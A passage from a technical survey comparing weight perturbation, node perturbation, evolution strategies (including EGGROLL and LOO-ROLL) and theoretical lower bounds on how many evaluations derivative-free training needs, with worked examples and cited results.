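| Weight perturbation | (kq + 2)V/B + (kq + 1)S | [(kq + 2)V + (kq + 1)S]/B |
| Node perturbation | (k + 2)V/B + (k + 1)S | [(k + 2)V + (k + 1)S]/B |

Separate perturbations for each example are much better, but they are impractical for weights because each example would need its own copy of the weight matrix. A graphics processor is fast because it multiplies one matrix by many examples at once. Adding separate noise to each unit's output requires almost no extra computation. Together, the two advantages can reduce the variance by a factor of up to Bq, which is 128,000 for the 1,000-by-1,000 layer and a batch of 128.

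The calculation assumes that every example has its own score. An ordinary loss meets this condition because it is an average over examples, and *An Educated Guess* notes that a batch of 128 then gives 128 changes in loss from each perturbed run. If the whole batch has only one score, the noise on all its examples is a single perturbation of kB values, for k outputs and B examples. With 1,000 outputs and 1,000 examples, that is a million values, as many as there are weights.

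Giving every example the same noise would bring the number back to k, but would measure only the effect of shifting a unit's output equally in every example. Züge, Klos and Memmesheimer (2022), in *Weight Perturbation Learning Performs Similarly or Better than Node Perturbation*, make this point about tasks in which a network acts over T steps and gets one score at the end. Mathematically, the steps are like the examples in a batch.

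Züge and colleagues analysed a linear layer that learns to produce a fixed sequence from inputs that vary in only m independent directions, where m can be much smaller than the number of inputs. At the best learning rate, weight and node perturbation then remove the same fraction of the error per trial, 1/(km + 2). Weight perturbation is no slower despite using more noise values, because noise in weights the inputs don't use does not affect the output. Those weights drift at random, which matters only if a later task uses them.

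Weight perturbation also reaches a lower final error when the noise has finite size. If both methods disturb the output equally, the final error is proportional to T for node perturbation and to m for weight perturbation, and m cannot exceed T. Weight noise changes the outputs only in ways that some setting of the weights could produce, whereas node noise also causes changes that no weights could produce. Those extra changes affect the score, which only makes the useful part of the change in score harder to detect.

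In one simulation, Züge and colleagues trained a layer to trace a butterfly over 500 time steps from the activity of 500 units, which had an effective dimension of only about 5. Weight perturbation learned faster than node perturbation at first and ended with a lower error. They also trained a network with 110 units and 79,510 weights to recognize handwritten digits, using one score per batch. Weight perturbation's accuracy rose from about 69% with one image per batch to 92% with 1,000. Node perturbation reached about 86% at every batch size, and gradient descent reached 95–98%.

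Weight perturbation did better than node perturbation even with 100 images per batch, when the weight noise had 79,510 values and the node noise only 11,000. *Approaching Backpropagation Accuracy with Weight Perturbation on MNIST* (2026) accordingly notes, citing Züge and colleagues, that parameter count alone does not determine which method is more efficient. But in *An Educated Guess*, with a separate loss for every image, node perturbation beat weight perturbation on a similar network that classified clothing.

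A language model applies the same weights to every token, so a task with a single reward for a whole answer, such as the Countdown puzzles, is extended in time in the same sense. Adding independent noise to a layer's 1,000 outputs at each token of a 1,000-token answer would require a million noise values, so node perturbation would lose its advantage over perturbing a million weights.

### Shared weights and noise in every layer

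Convolutional layers weaken the advantage for a similar reason, since many units share each weight. Oripov and colleagues describe a network of about a million parameters whose first convolutional layer has 480 weights and 37,632 units, so perturbing the weights in that layer takes far fewer random numbers. One of the ordinary layers has 331,968 weights and only 192 units. The whole network has 132,106 units, about an eighth of its parameter count.

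If the experimenter adds noise to every layer of a network in the same run, each layer's gradient estimate includes changes in loss caused by noise in the other layers. *An Educated Guess* shows that these contributions cancel on average but add more variance with every layer perturbed. Perturbing one layer at a time avoids this but requires up to one extra run per layer for each update.

Noise added early in the network also travels forward and mixes with the noise added later. Dalm, van Gerven and Ahmad (2026) point out in *Node Perturbation Can Effectively Train Multi-Layer Neural Networks* that the standard method requires knowing exactly what noise entered at each layer, which may be impossible on a physical device. Their variant runs the network with and without noise and uses the difference in each layer's activity as the perturbation.

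The results for deeper networks are mixed. Hiratani, Mehta and colleagues (2022), in *On the Stability and Scalability of Node Perturbation Learning*, found that the learning time of a linear network with a hidden layer depends only weakly on the size of that layer. But they found that node perturbation is unstable when the network cannot reproduce its target exactly, because the weights drift at random until they become very large. According to Dalm and colleagues, Hiratani's group needed 100 to 1,000 times as many training cycles as with backpropagation, depending on the network's depth and width.

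### Noise along the directions of real activity

The outputs of a layer are correlated. If 1,000 units tend to rise and fall together in a few patterns, their activity may stay close to a space of perhaps 50 dimensions. Kang and colleagues restrict the noise to that space, which they call the neural manifold.

Kang and colleagues reason that the later layers of a network learn only from activity that occurs, because gradient descent changes a unit's incoming weights by multiples of the inputs it received. The later layers' response to any other pattern mostly reflects their random initial weights. In a network trained to classify small photographs, the researchers confirmed that the gradients of the outputs with respect to the units came to lie largely along the main directions of activity. They also varied the width of the layers a hundredfold and found that the dimension of the activity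 grew slowly with width.

Suppose that a layer has n units, that its activity spans m dimensions, and that a fraction α of the squared gradient lies within them. After N perturbations, the expected squared alignment is approximately

N/(N + n + 1) with noise in every direction

αN/(N + m + 1) with restricted noise

Restricting the noise helps when there are few perturbations. With n = 1,000, m = 50 and α = 0.8, fifty perturbations give an alignment of about 0.22 with unrestricted noise and 0.63 with restricted noise. After 10,000 perturbations, unrestricted noise gives the higher alignment, 0.95 against 0.89, because restricted noise cannot estimate the part of the gradient outside the 50 dimensions.

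Kang and colleagues use the noise to learn a second set of weights rather than to update the network's weights directly. They correlate the noise with changes in the network's outputs, and the weights learned this way carry errors back from the output to each layer. The output layer learns from exact gradients. The method therefore uses more information from each run than a single score provides, so its success does not show that a score alone would be enough.

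On the small photographs, restricted noise performed nearly as well as backpropagation and clearly better than unrestricted noise. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, it again beat unrestricted noise but performed worse than backpropagation. Kang and colleagues ran that test on AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, because tracking the directions of activity would have been too computationally demanding in newer models with more units.

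### Reinforcement learning as noise at the output

Werfel and colleagues took their node-perturbation rule from REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method of reinforcement learning. REINFORCE makes well-rewarded choices more likely. For each random choice, it subtracts a baseline, such as the average reward, from the reward and multiplies the result by the gradient of the choice's log-probability.

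REINFORCE applied to a noisy unit is exactly node perturbation. Suppose the unit's output is h + σφ, where φ is Gaussian noise, and REINFORCE treats this output as a random choice. The slope of the output's log-probability with respect to h is φ/σ. If the baseline is the score without noise, REINFORCE multiplies the change in score by φ/σ, as step 4 does. *Statistical Mechanics of Node-perturbation Learning with Noisy Baseline* (2017) also describes node perturbation as reinforcement learning with a single reward.

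A language model already has noise at its output. The network computes a number called a logit for each token in its vocabulary, converts the logits into probabilities, and samples the next token from them. The derivative of the chosen token's log-probability is 1 − p with respect to its own logit, where p is its probability, and −q with respect to any other token's logit, where q is that token's probability. These derivatives average zero over the random choice of token, as the noise in node perturbation does.

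Suppose three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the model picks the second. The "noise" is then (−0.5, 0.7, −0.2). If the answer earns a reward of 1 and the baseline is 0.4, the estimated gradient of the expected reward with respect to the logits is 0.6 times the noise, or (−0.30, 0.42, −0.12). An update in this direction raises the second logit and lowers the others.

Policy-gradient training then uses backpropagation to find the weight changes that would shift the logits in this way. Backpropagation does for the whole network what multiplying by the inputs does for one layer. It adds no random error, so only the slopes at the output are noisy. For each token, the squared length of the noise averages 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities, which is below 1 however large the vocabulary. The variance at the output therefore depends on how many uncertain choices an answer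 contains and how much the rewards vary, not on the number of weights. This helps explain how one reward per answer can train a model with billions of weights.

Sampling tokens gives an estimate of the gradient of the expected reward that is correct on average, with no error from a finite step, so the noise does not have to be small, as it does in node perturbation. But if the model is almost certain of every token, there is almost no noise to learn from.

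Node perturbation requires adding noise inside the model and reading the inputs to each layer. Someone running a model with published weights can do both without computing a derivative, but someone who only sees outputs through an API can't do either. An API caller can still score the sampled answers and, if the API reveals output probabilities, could estimate how some of those probabilities should change. Turning that estimate into weight changes requires the model's activations and weights, which the API doesn't provide.

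## Evolution strategies: averaging many perturbed copies

Evolution strategies (ES) train a model by scoring a population of randomly perturbed copies and averaging the perturbations, weighted by score. The name covers a family of methods that began in the 1960s. The earliest compared a parent with one perturbed offspring and kept the better of the two (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026, *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*). The version that researchers now apply to neural networks discards all the copies and uses their scores only to calculate how to move the parent, in almost the same way as weight perturbation. It needs only forward access to the model.

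### The algorithm

Work on ES usually refers to a reward R instead of a loss. One update of the version that Dailey and colleagues used on language models goes like this:

1. Draw N perturbations z₁ to z_N, each a list of d independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance 1.
2. For each perturbation, make a copy of the model with parameters θ + σzᵢ and measure its reward Rᵢ.
3. Subtract the population's average reward from each Rᵢ and divide by the population's standard deviation. The result is the copy's z-score, Zᵢ.
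4. Multiply each perturbation by its copy's z-score and average the results.
5. Multiply this average by the learning rate α, add it to θ, and discard the copies.

In symbols:

θ ← θ + (α/N) Σᵢ Zᵢzᵢ

Take a model with two parameters, a reward of 10 and unknown slopes of 3 and −2. With σ = 0.1, four copies might turn out as follows:

| Copy | Perturbation | Reward | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.5, −1.0) | 10.35 | 1.18 |
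| 2 | (−1.2, 0.3) | 9.58 | −1.55 |
| 3 | (1.0, 0.8) | 10.14 | 0.43 |
| 4 | (−0.4, −0.6) | 10.00 | −0.06 |

The weighted average of the perturbations is (0.73, −0.32), which has an alignment of 0.98 with the true gradient. Copy 2 did worst and has the most influence, because its negative z-score moves the parent in the direction opposite to its perturbation.

### The gradient of a blurred reward

The formula for weight perturbation came from measuring slopes. ES has another derivation, which also works for a reward that has no useful slope. Instead of the parent's own reward, consider the average reward of the whole cloud of possible copies around it:

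J(θ) = average of R(θ + σz) over random z

Changing θ moves the cloud but leaves the reward at each point in parameter space as it was. The slope of J therefore depends only on how fast the probability of each point changes as the cloud moves. For a Gaussian cloud, that rate is the probability multiplied by z/σ, so

∇J(θ) = (1/σ) × average of R(θ + σz)·z

This formula contains no derivative of R. Suppose a one-parameter model passes a test, earning a reward of 1, only if its parameter is above zero. When the parameter is at −σ, the reward and its slope are both 0. Yet about 15.9% of the perturbed copies pass, and this share rises at a rate of 0.242/σ as the parameter moves towards zero. The formula gives the same slope, because the average of R·z is 0.242. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, describe J as a Gaussian-blurred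 version of the original objective.

### When this is weight perturbation and when it is not

If ES uses raw rewards instead of z-scores, its estimate is the one-sided weight-perturbation formula without the parent's score subtracted. Omitting that subtraction changes the estimate's error but not its average. *Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* (2020) shows that the gap between the two estimates is proportional to the parent's reward and shrinks as 1/√N. Subtracting the population's average reward, as in step 3, removes most of the gap even when N is small. Salimans and colleagues evaluated mirrored pairs of copies, at θ + σz and θ − σz, which is the two-sided version of weight perturbation.

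The error formula for weight perturbation therefore also applies to ES if the reward is nearly linear over the size of the perturbation.

As σ grows, the gradient of J can move away from the gradient of R at the parent. The two are equal for a quadratic reward at any σ, because blurring then changes the reward by the same amount everywhere, so any difference comes from third and higher derivatives. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, prove that the two gradients converge as models grow if σ shrinks faster than 1/√d, and that for some cubic rewards the gap grows in proportion to σ²d. For 7 billion parameters, 1/√d is 0.000012, and Dailey and colleagues used a σ of 0.001. This doesn't prove that their σ was too large, because the theorem concerns how σ must change with d and leaves the constants open. But it does mean that nobody can simply assume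 σ is small enough for the two gradients to nearly agree in a large model.

*ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (Lehman, Chen and colleagues, 2017) shows the effect of a large σ on rewards that depend on two parameters. One reward landscape was a hill with its top cut out, so that the reward at the centre was zero. With σ = 0.16, ES settled in the hole, where the parent's reward was lowest, because most of the copies landed on the high ring around it. With σ = 0.002, it stopped at the edge of the hole, as ordinary gradient ascent did. On another landscape, ES with σ = 0.18 crossed a strip of zero reward that stopped gradient ascent, but only if the reward was higher beyond the strip. On a path that narrowed as it rose, a large σ hindered ES because too many copies landed outside it.

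They then tested whether the same effect occurs in a network with about 167,000 weights that makes a simulated humanoid walk. They took controllers with similar rewards from ES, a genetic algorithm and TRPO, a policy-gradient method, and added new noise with σ = 0.02 to the weights of each. ES controllers kept significantly more of their reward. The test favours ES because ES had trained with exactly this noise, whereas TRPO had trained with no noise in its weights. For the same reason, the result supports the claim that ES had optimized the reward of the cloud, not just of the parent. Lehman and colleagues leave open whether this robustness has other uses.

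Normalising the rewards also changes the update, because dividing by the standard deviation discards the steepness of the reward. Dailey and colleagues calculate that for a linear reward and exact scores, the update moves the parent by an average of α along the gradient, whatever the gradient's length. The total length of the update is about α√(d/N), even if the rewards are pure chance. With observation noise as large as the real differences between copies, the average movement along the gradient falls to 0.71α and the total length stays the same. Unlike gradient descent steps, these updates don't get shorter near an optimum unless the trainer reduces α.

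Salimans and colleagues replaced each reward with its rank in the population, which stops one extreme score from dominating the update. The resulting update depends only on the order of the copies and no longer estimates the gradient of the average reward. For language models, Sarkar and colleagues instead subtracted the average score on each question before averaging over questions, so that a copy neither gains nor loses from the questions' difficulty. They divided by one standard deviation for the whole batch.

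An alternative to averaging is to move towards the best copy alone. For a linear reward and N = 30, the best perturbation has a component along the gradient of about 2.0 on average, so its alignment is about 2.0/√d. Averaging all 30 perturbations, weighted by their scores, gives about √30/√d, or 5.5/√d. Dailey and colleagues compared the two methods on small Sudoku puzzles with a 7-billion-parameter language model, scaling the best perturbation down to the length of a normal update. Moving towards the best copy improved the model, but averaging improved it considerably more.

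In the same experiments, the parent kept improving even when all 30 copies scored worse than the parent. A method that only accepts better offspring would have stopped. ES continues because subtracting the average score removes the loss the copies share and leaves the differences between them.

### Games, simulated robots and handwritten digits

Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI used ES in 2017 to train networks to play Atari games and control simulated robots. Its main attraction was speed on many processors. Each processor has the random seeds of all the others and can regenerate their perturbations, so it only has to send its copy's reward, a single number. With 1,440 cores, they trained a humanoid to walk in 10 minutes, compared with about 11 hours on a single 18-core machine.

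On 51 Atari games, ES did better than A3C, a reinforcement-learning method, on 23 and worse on 28. ES used about three times as many frames of play but roughly the same computation, because it needed no backpropagation. On the harder robot tasks, it took up to eight times as much simulated experience as TRPO to reach the same performance.

Accounts of the population size differ. Sarkar and colleagues give a maximum of 1,440, but in the 2017 paper that is the number of parallel workers. *On the Relationship Between the OpenAI Evolution Strategy and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Zhang, Clune and Stanley, 2017) reports that the released code used 10,000 copies per update. Lehman and colleagues, who reused the settings for the humanoid task, also used 10,000 trial runs per update.

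Salimans and colleagues argued that ES has an advantage when episodes are long. Policy-gradient methods add randomness to every action. If the final reward depends only weakly on any single action, the gradient estimate for an episode of T actions contains T unrelated noise terms, and its variance grows almost in proportion to T. ES perturbs the weights once per episode, so its variance doesn't depend on T. To test this, they trained a network to play Pong, varying how often it chose an action from every frame to every fourth frame. The network learned about equally fast at each setting, in around 100 updates.

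The variance of ES still grows with d, however, so long episodes favour ES only if T is large enough to outweigh that growth. Policy-gradient methods can also reduce the effect of T by giving less weight to distant rewards or by predicting future reward, though either may introduce bias.

"Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning" (Salimans et al., 2017) argues that adding parameters does not necessarily make a task harder for ES. Suppose a linear model receives every input twice, with separate weights for the two copies. It has twice as many parameters, but only the sum of each pair of weights affects its output. ES learns exactly as fast as before once the noise and learning rate are scaled down to match. The estimated gradient is less accurate, but all the additional error is in directions that have no effect on the output. In the paper's experiments, larger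 networks gave slightly better results.

Zhang and colleagues measured the accuracy of the gradient estimates on handwritten digit recognition, a task for which backpropagation gives the true gradient. Their network had 3,274,634 parameters, and they used σ = 0.002. With 10,000 copies per update, the correlation between the estimate and the true gradient (practically the same as their alignment here) was 3.9% throughout training. After 2,000 updates, the network classified 96.99% of test images correctly, compared with 98.69% after the same number of updates with exact gradients.

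These figures agree with the theory. Kang and colleagues' formula for alignment predicts 5.5% for 10,000 independent directions and 3.9% for 5,000, so the copies were probably mirrored pairs, with each pair testing one direction. Zhang and colleagues also found that reaching a correlation of 20% took about 274,000 copies, and the formula predicts 20% for 137,000 pairs.

An alignment of 3.9% means that the squared error is about 650 times the squared length of the gradient. If training slowed in proportion, 2,000 such updates would achieve about as much as three updates with exact gradients. The network learned much faster than that. One reason may be that exact gradients are also noisy when computed on small batches. The gradients from two random batches of 50 images had a correlation of only 39%.

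Zhang and colleagues confirmed that the low alignment was what mattered by adding random noise to exact gradients until they were as inaccurate as the ES estimates. Training with these noisy gradients produced almost the same learning curve as ES. It also took much less computation, so they used it to predict the results of longer training. After 40,000 updates, accuracy was 98.39% with an alignment of 4%, 98.99% with 20%, and 99.11% with exact gradients.

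However, 2,000 updates with 10,000 copies each take 20 million evaluations. Digit recognition is also an easy task, and Zhang and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to other problems of similar size.

### EGGROLL: perturbations from thin matrices

Ordinary ES is slow on graphics processors because every copy has its own weights. The processor has to fetch or generate a full set of weights for each copy, then uses each weight only once. In November 2025, Sarkar and colleagues removed most of this overhead with a method called EGGROLL.

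For a weight matrix W with m rows and n columns, EGGROLL draws a list a of m random numbers and a list b of n. The noise for the weight in row i and column j is the product aᵢbⱼ. Such a perturbation has rank one, meaning that all its rows are multiples of one another. More generally, EGGROLL can add up r products of this kind and divide by √r, which amounts to multiplying two thin matrices with r columns each. For an input x, a rank-one copy computes

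(W + σabᵀ)x = Wx + σ(b·x)a

Because all the copies share W, the processor can calculate Wx for all of them in one large multiplication. Each copy then only has to compute the single number b·x and add a multiple of a. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, that takes 8,192 random numbers per copy instead of 16.8 million. Sarkar and colleagues report up to 91% of the speed of simply running the model, and about a hundred times the speed of ordinary ES when the model has billions of parameters and the population is large. The total update need not have low rank, because it sums different perturbations from all the copies.

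Their largest population was 1,048,576, which they used to train a small language model from scratch. The model had 6 layers, a width of 256 and weights stored as 8-bit integers, which backpropagation handles badly. They tried populations from 2 upwards, always with 16 sequences of text per update, and a population of 2 did far worse than the large ones. The best result was a loss of 3.40 bits per byte, compared with 3.58 for a transformer (the usual architecture for language models) of the same depth and width trained with backpropagation. The largest population took about 180 times as many GPU-hours as the transformer, so the result shows that far more computation can make up for limited data. The transformer was also trained with plain gradient descent instead of Adam, the more common choice. Training from scratch with a million copies is very different from fine-tuning, for which Qiu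 and colleagues used only 30.

Sarkar and colleagues also fine-tuned RWKV-7 models, which need little memory per answer, so many copies can run at once. On the Countdown puzzles, a model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 35% accuracy with EGGROLL. With the same hardware and time, it reached 23% with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares several answers to the same question. EGGROLL generated 1,024 answers in parallel and GRPO only 64, because backpropagation takes more memory. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, EGGROLL generated 8,192 answers in parallel on 8 processors and again beat GRPO. A model with 14 billion parameters improved from 13% to 30% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and from 7% to 33% on the 2025 AIME.

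EGGROLL was compared with ordinary ES on 16 reinforcement-learning tasks with small networks to check that low-rank noise does not hurt performance. EGGROLL did better on 7 tasks, about equally well on 7 and worse on 2.

### Low-rank noise does not reduce the variance

A rank-one perturbation of a 4,096-wide matrix contains only 8,192 random numbers, but its error is not correspondingly small. Node perturbation has a smaller error because it multiplies the estimated output slopes by the layer's actual inputs. EGGROLL multiplies by the random list b instead, and it still has to derive estimates for all mn weights from one change in score.

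If the entries of a and b are coin flips, each product aᵢbⱼ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and any two of the products are uncorrelated. The squared slope along the perturbation therefore averages ‖g‖², and the perturbation's squared length is always mn. Multiplying these two quantities and subtracting ‖g‖² gives an expected squared error of (mn − 1)‖g‖², the same as when every weight has its own coin flip.

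With Gaussian numbers, low rank makes the error slightly larger. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, prove that for a linear reward and N directions it is

[mn + 1 + 2(m + n + 1)/r]/N · ‖g‖²

The last term in the brackets is the cost of low rank. It grows with the width of the matrix, while the main term grows with the square of the width:

| Matrix | Independent noise (N = 1) | Rank-one noise (N = 1) | Increase |
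|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 | 257 ‖g‖² | 323 ‖g‖² | 25.7% |
| 1,024 × 1,024 | 1,048,577 ‖g‖² | 1,052,675 ‖g‖² | 0.391% |
| 4,096 × 4,096 | 16,777,217 ‖g‖² | 16,793,603 ‖g‖² | 0.098% |

The number of directions needed for a given accuracy still grows in proportion to d. EGGROLL reduces the compute per evaluation, which allows more evaluations. Kaya and Hashemi checked the formula on 16 × 16 pieces of a real language model, which are small enough for the difference to be visible. They measured an increase of 26.4% for rank one.

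Low rank can also bias the update if σ is large, because EGGROLL uses a formula that is exact only for fully Gaussian noise. Kaya and Hashemi constructed a reward for which the average rank-one update pushes the parent away from an optimum. The bias is zero for quadratic rewards and otherwise shrinks in proportion to σ²/r when σ is small. They saw little sign of this bias in the language model, where the average update had an alignment of at least 0.98 with the true gradient at every rank they tried. Raising the rank from 1 to 8 did not consistently increase reward on Countdown or GSM8K and made each update 12–25% slower. Raising σ from 0.001 to 0.004 cut the average reward by 70–100%.

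Kaya and Hashemi's own modification, LOO-ROLL, reduces the error by dropping the mirrored pairs. It evaluates each perturbation once and subtracts the average score of all the other copies from that perturbation's score. The same number of evaluations then covers twice as many directions, which roughly halved the squared error in parts of a language model. Kaya and Hashemi compared LOO-ROLL with EGGROLL in 14 fine-tuning settings, on models with up to 14 billion parameters. When both methods had the same number of updates and evaluations, the lower error made no clear difference in 13 of the 14 settings. When LOO-ROLL used the same number of directions as EGGROLL and the time saved went to more updates, it did significantly better in 11. The largest model's accuracy on GSM8K was 79% with LOO-ROLL, up from 71% with EGGROLL. In these settings, increasing the number of updates improved results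 much more than increasing the accuracy of each update.

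## How variance slows training in theory

The third premise of the pessimistic case is that training slows in proportion to the error of the estimated gradient. For weight perturbation, this follows from a short calculation about the learning rate. Later proofs extend it to every algorithm, but only for certain functions.

### The descent lemma

Suppose that the slope of the loss along any straight line changes by at most ℓ per unit of distance. Mathematicians call such a loss smooth, and ℓ is its largest curvature. If a trainer with learning rate η moves the parameters by −ηĝ, the loss changes by at most

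−η g·ĝ + (ℓ/2)η²‖ĝ‖²

The first term is the change that the slopes predict, and the second is the most that curvature can add to it. Because the estimate ĝ equals the true gradient g on average, the expected change is at most

−η‖g‖² + (ℓ/2)η² E‖ĝ‖²

This is the descent lemma, which Malladi and colleagues apply to weight perturbation. Errors in the gradient estimate average out in the slope term, but they add to the curvature term because they make the estimate longer.

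The average squared length of the estimate is the squared length of the gradient plus the expected squared error. With coin-flip noise, that is

E‖ĝ‖² = κ‖g‖², where κ = (d + N − 1)/N

Malladi and colleagues derive the same factor for directions drawn uniformly from a sphere. The lemma then guarantees a decrease in the loss only if η is below 2/(ℓκ). The guaranteed decrease is largest at η = 1/(ℓκ), where it equals ‖g‖²/(2ℓκ). An exact gradient has κ = 1, so estimating the gradient by perturbation divides both the upper limit on the learning rate and the largest guaranteed decrease by κ.

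For a model with 7 billion parameters, matching 625 exact updates, the number Malladi and colleagues used with backpropagation, would take the following with two-sided estimates:

| Directions per update (N) | κ | Updates | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 billion | 4.4 trillion | 8.8 trillion |
| 30 | 233 million | 146 billion | 8.8 trillion |
| 1,000 | 7 million | 4.4 billion | 8.8 trillion |

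At a thousand evaluations a second, this would take about 280 years. Averaging more directions doesn't reduce the total while N is far below d, because doubling N doubles both the usable learning rate and the number of evaluations per update. Matching one exact update takes about 2d evaluations, whereas measuring every slope separately would take d + 1.

The loss could fall faster than the lemma guarantees. But on a round bowl, where the loss is (ℓ/2)‖θ‖² and curves equally in every direction, the formula is exact. Gradient descent with exact slopes reaches the bottom in one step. With a single random direction, the best learning rate takes the model to the lowest point on a randomly oriented line, which removes only 1/d of the loss on average. With 7 billion parameters, it takes 7 billion updates to cut the loss to 37% of its starting value and 32 billion to cut it to 1%.

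The fraction of the loss removed, 1/κ, is approximately the square of the alignment. An alignment of 0.1 therefore gives about 1% of the progress of an exact gradient.

This comparison assumes that training with exact gradients uses the best learning rate the curvature allows. If exact-gradient training used a rate a thousand times smaller, an estimate with κ = 100 could use the same rate and lose only about 5% of the progress. An estimate with κ of several billion would still need a much smaller rate and would train far more slowly.

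### Bounds for every algorithm when values are noisy

The descent lemma applies to one way of using the measurements. Another algorithm might need fewer evaluations if it remembers old measurements or uses them to choose its next direction. To limit how much any algorithm could improve, mathematicians prove lower bounds, which show that for any algorithm, some function in a given class requires at least a certain number of evaluations.

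Many of these bounds are for convex functions, which are bowl-shaped in the sense that a straight line between any two points on the graph never passes below the graph. A strongly convex function also curves upwards by at least a fixed positive amount in every direction. Unless stated otherwise, the error ε is the function's value at the algorithm's final answer minus its minimum value.

In *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization* (2012), Jamieson, Nowak and Recht proved a lower bound on error for smooth, strongly convex functions of d parameters, where each evaluation contains independent noise of variance s². After T evaluations, any algorithm has an expected error of at least a constant times √(d·s²/T) on some such function. With noisy gradients, the error can fall as fast as 1/T.

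In their proof, the algorithm must work out which of at least 2^(d/8) functions it is minimizing. Each function is a round bowl with its lowest point at a different corner of a small d-dimensional cube. Any two of these corners differ in at least an eighth of their coordinates, so choosing the wrong bowl leaves a substantial error. But the bowls have such similar values that each noisy evaluation gives little evidence about which one is right.

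Shamir (2012) pointed out in *On the Complexity of Bandit and Derivative-Free Stochastic Convex Optimization* that this cube shrinks as T grows. He proved that, for a region of fixed size, the best possible error is of order d²/T for quadratic functions and d/√T for smooth, strongly convex functions in general. In both cases, the number of evaluations needed for a given accuracy grows as d².

The d² factor comes from the trade-off between noise and perturbation size. Noise adds d·s²/(2σ²) to the squared error of a two-sided estimate, and a perturbation moves the model a distance of about σ√d. Keeping that distance fixed at ρ requires σ² = ρ²/d, which turns the noise term into d²s²/(2ρ²).

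One might hope that a smoother function would reduce this cost, since a trainer could take larger steps without much bias. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Minimax Rates for Highly Smooth Strongly Convex Zeroth-Order Optimization*, proved that it does not. They considered strongly convex functions with smoothness of order β, where β = 3 means that the curvature changes at a bounded rate and higher values restrict further derivatives. With independent Gaussian noise in every evaluation, the number of evaluations needed is of order

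d²·ε^(−β/(β−1))

Raising β from 3 to 4 lowers the exponent of 1/ε from 1.5 to 1.33, but the factor d² remains. For 7 billion parameters, d² is 4.9 × 10¹⁹. With far fewer evaluations than that, the worst-case error stays close to its starting value. *Minimax Oracle Call Complexity, Rounds and Admissible Noise in Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2026) extends the result to functions that are convex but not strongly convex, and to evaluations with systematic as well as random errors.

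### Two evaluations with the same noise

The extra factor of d disappears if two evaluations share their noise. *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization* (Duchi, Jordan and colleagues, 2014) studies convex functions with bounded slopes. Each function is the average of a loss over random samples, just as a training loss is an average over examples. At each of k steps, the algorithm receives a new sample and evaluates the loss on it at one or more points.

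With one evaluation per step, the error after k steps with d parameters is at least of order d/√k on some function. With two evaluations of the same sample per step, the best achievable error is of order √(d/k), and with m evaluations it is √(d/(mk)). An algorithm that uses the full gradient for each sample achieves 1/√k. Reaching error ε therefore takes about d²/ε² steps with one evaluation each, d/ε² with two, and 1/ε² with gradients.

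The second evaluation helps so much because most of the sample's effect cancels when one result is subtracted from the other, as when a trainer tests both perturbed models on the same batch. The algorithm can then make the perturbation very small without magnifying the noise. Answers sampled separately through an API usually each have their own noise, which does not cancel.

Duchi and colleagues achieved the two-evaluation rate with ordinary random perturbation. For this class of functions, no scheme for choosing directions or using past results can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor.

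### Exact values

Proofs that count noisy evidence don't apply to exact measurements, because one real number can contain unlimited information. Suppose that a linear loss has slopes 3, 2 and 1, and the trainer knows only that each slope is a whole number from 0 to 9. Evaluating the loss once at (1, 10, 100) gives 3 + 20 + 100 = 123, which reveals all three slopes. Until 2026, the best lower bounds for algorithms that receive only exact values of convex functions with bounded slopes were no higher than those for algorithms that receive gradients.

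Kerger (2026), in *Closing the Oracle-Complexity Gap in Derivative-Free Convex Optimization*, proved that a deterministic algorithm using only exact values of these functions needs at least about d²/log d evaluations to reach an error proportional to 1/√d. About d gradients are enough to reach the same error. The AI model GPT-5.6 Sol Pro found the proof, and Kerger verified it with the proof checker Lean.

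Kerger's argument does not cover algorithms that choose their queries at random, as weight perturbation does. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) included these algorithms in *Near-Optimal Lower Bounds for Randomized Algorithms in Exact Value Zeroth-Order Convex Optimization*. They showed that, up to logarithmic factors, any algorithm needs d·min(d, 1/ε²) exact evaluations, which is again d times the number of gradients that would be enough.

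A simple method for minimizing a smooth convex function uses d + 1 evaluations to measure the slope along each of the d parameters, then takes a step of accelerated gradient descent, which converges faster than the standard version. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) proved in *Near-Optimal Deterministic Exact-Value Complexity for Smooth Convex Optimization* that no deterministic algorithm improves on this by more than a constant factor at moderate accuracy. The high-accuracy case remains open, as does the question of whether randomized algorithms could do better. *Near-Optimal Exact-Value Zeroth-Order Complexity for Smooth Strongly Convex Optimization* (2026) finds the same factor of d when the function is also strongly convex.

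Neural network losses are not convex. *On Global Joint Lower Bounds in Zeroth-Order Nonconvex Optimization* (Xia and Yuan, 2026) gives the closest result, which covers smooth functions of any shape. Finding the minimum of such a function is generally infeasible, so the goal is a point where the gradient has length at most ε. Finding one takes at least d/ε² exact evaluations, or d/ε⁴ evaluations on random samples, even if the algorithm can test the same sample repeatedly. With gradients, the corresponding numbers are 1/ε² and 1/ε⁴.

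The number of evaluations needed grows with the product of a dimension factor and an accuracy factor. This was not obvious, because an algorithm might have learned the useful directions once, in about d evaluations, and used them for the rest of training. Xia and Yuan rule this out with a function that has about 1/ε² stages, each with a new hidden direction that the earlier stages do not reveal. Their construction requires d to be somewhat larger than 1/ε², which leaves room for all these directions.

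The table gives the order of the number of evaluations needed on the hardest functions in each class, leaving out constants and logarithms:

| Result | Functions | Values | Evaluations | With gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jamieson and colleagues | Smooth, strongly convex | Independent noise | At least d/ε² | 1/ε |
| Shamir | Quadratic | Independent noise | d²/ε | 1/ε |
| Zhang, Wu and colleagues | Strongly convex, smoothness β | Independent noise | d²/ε^(β/(β−1)) | 1/ε |
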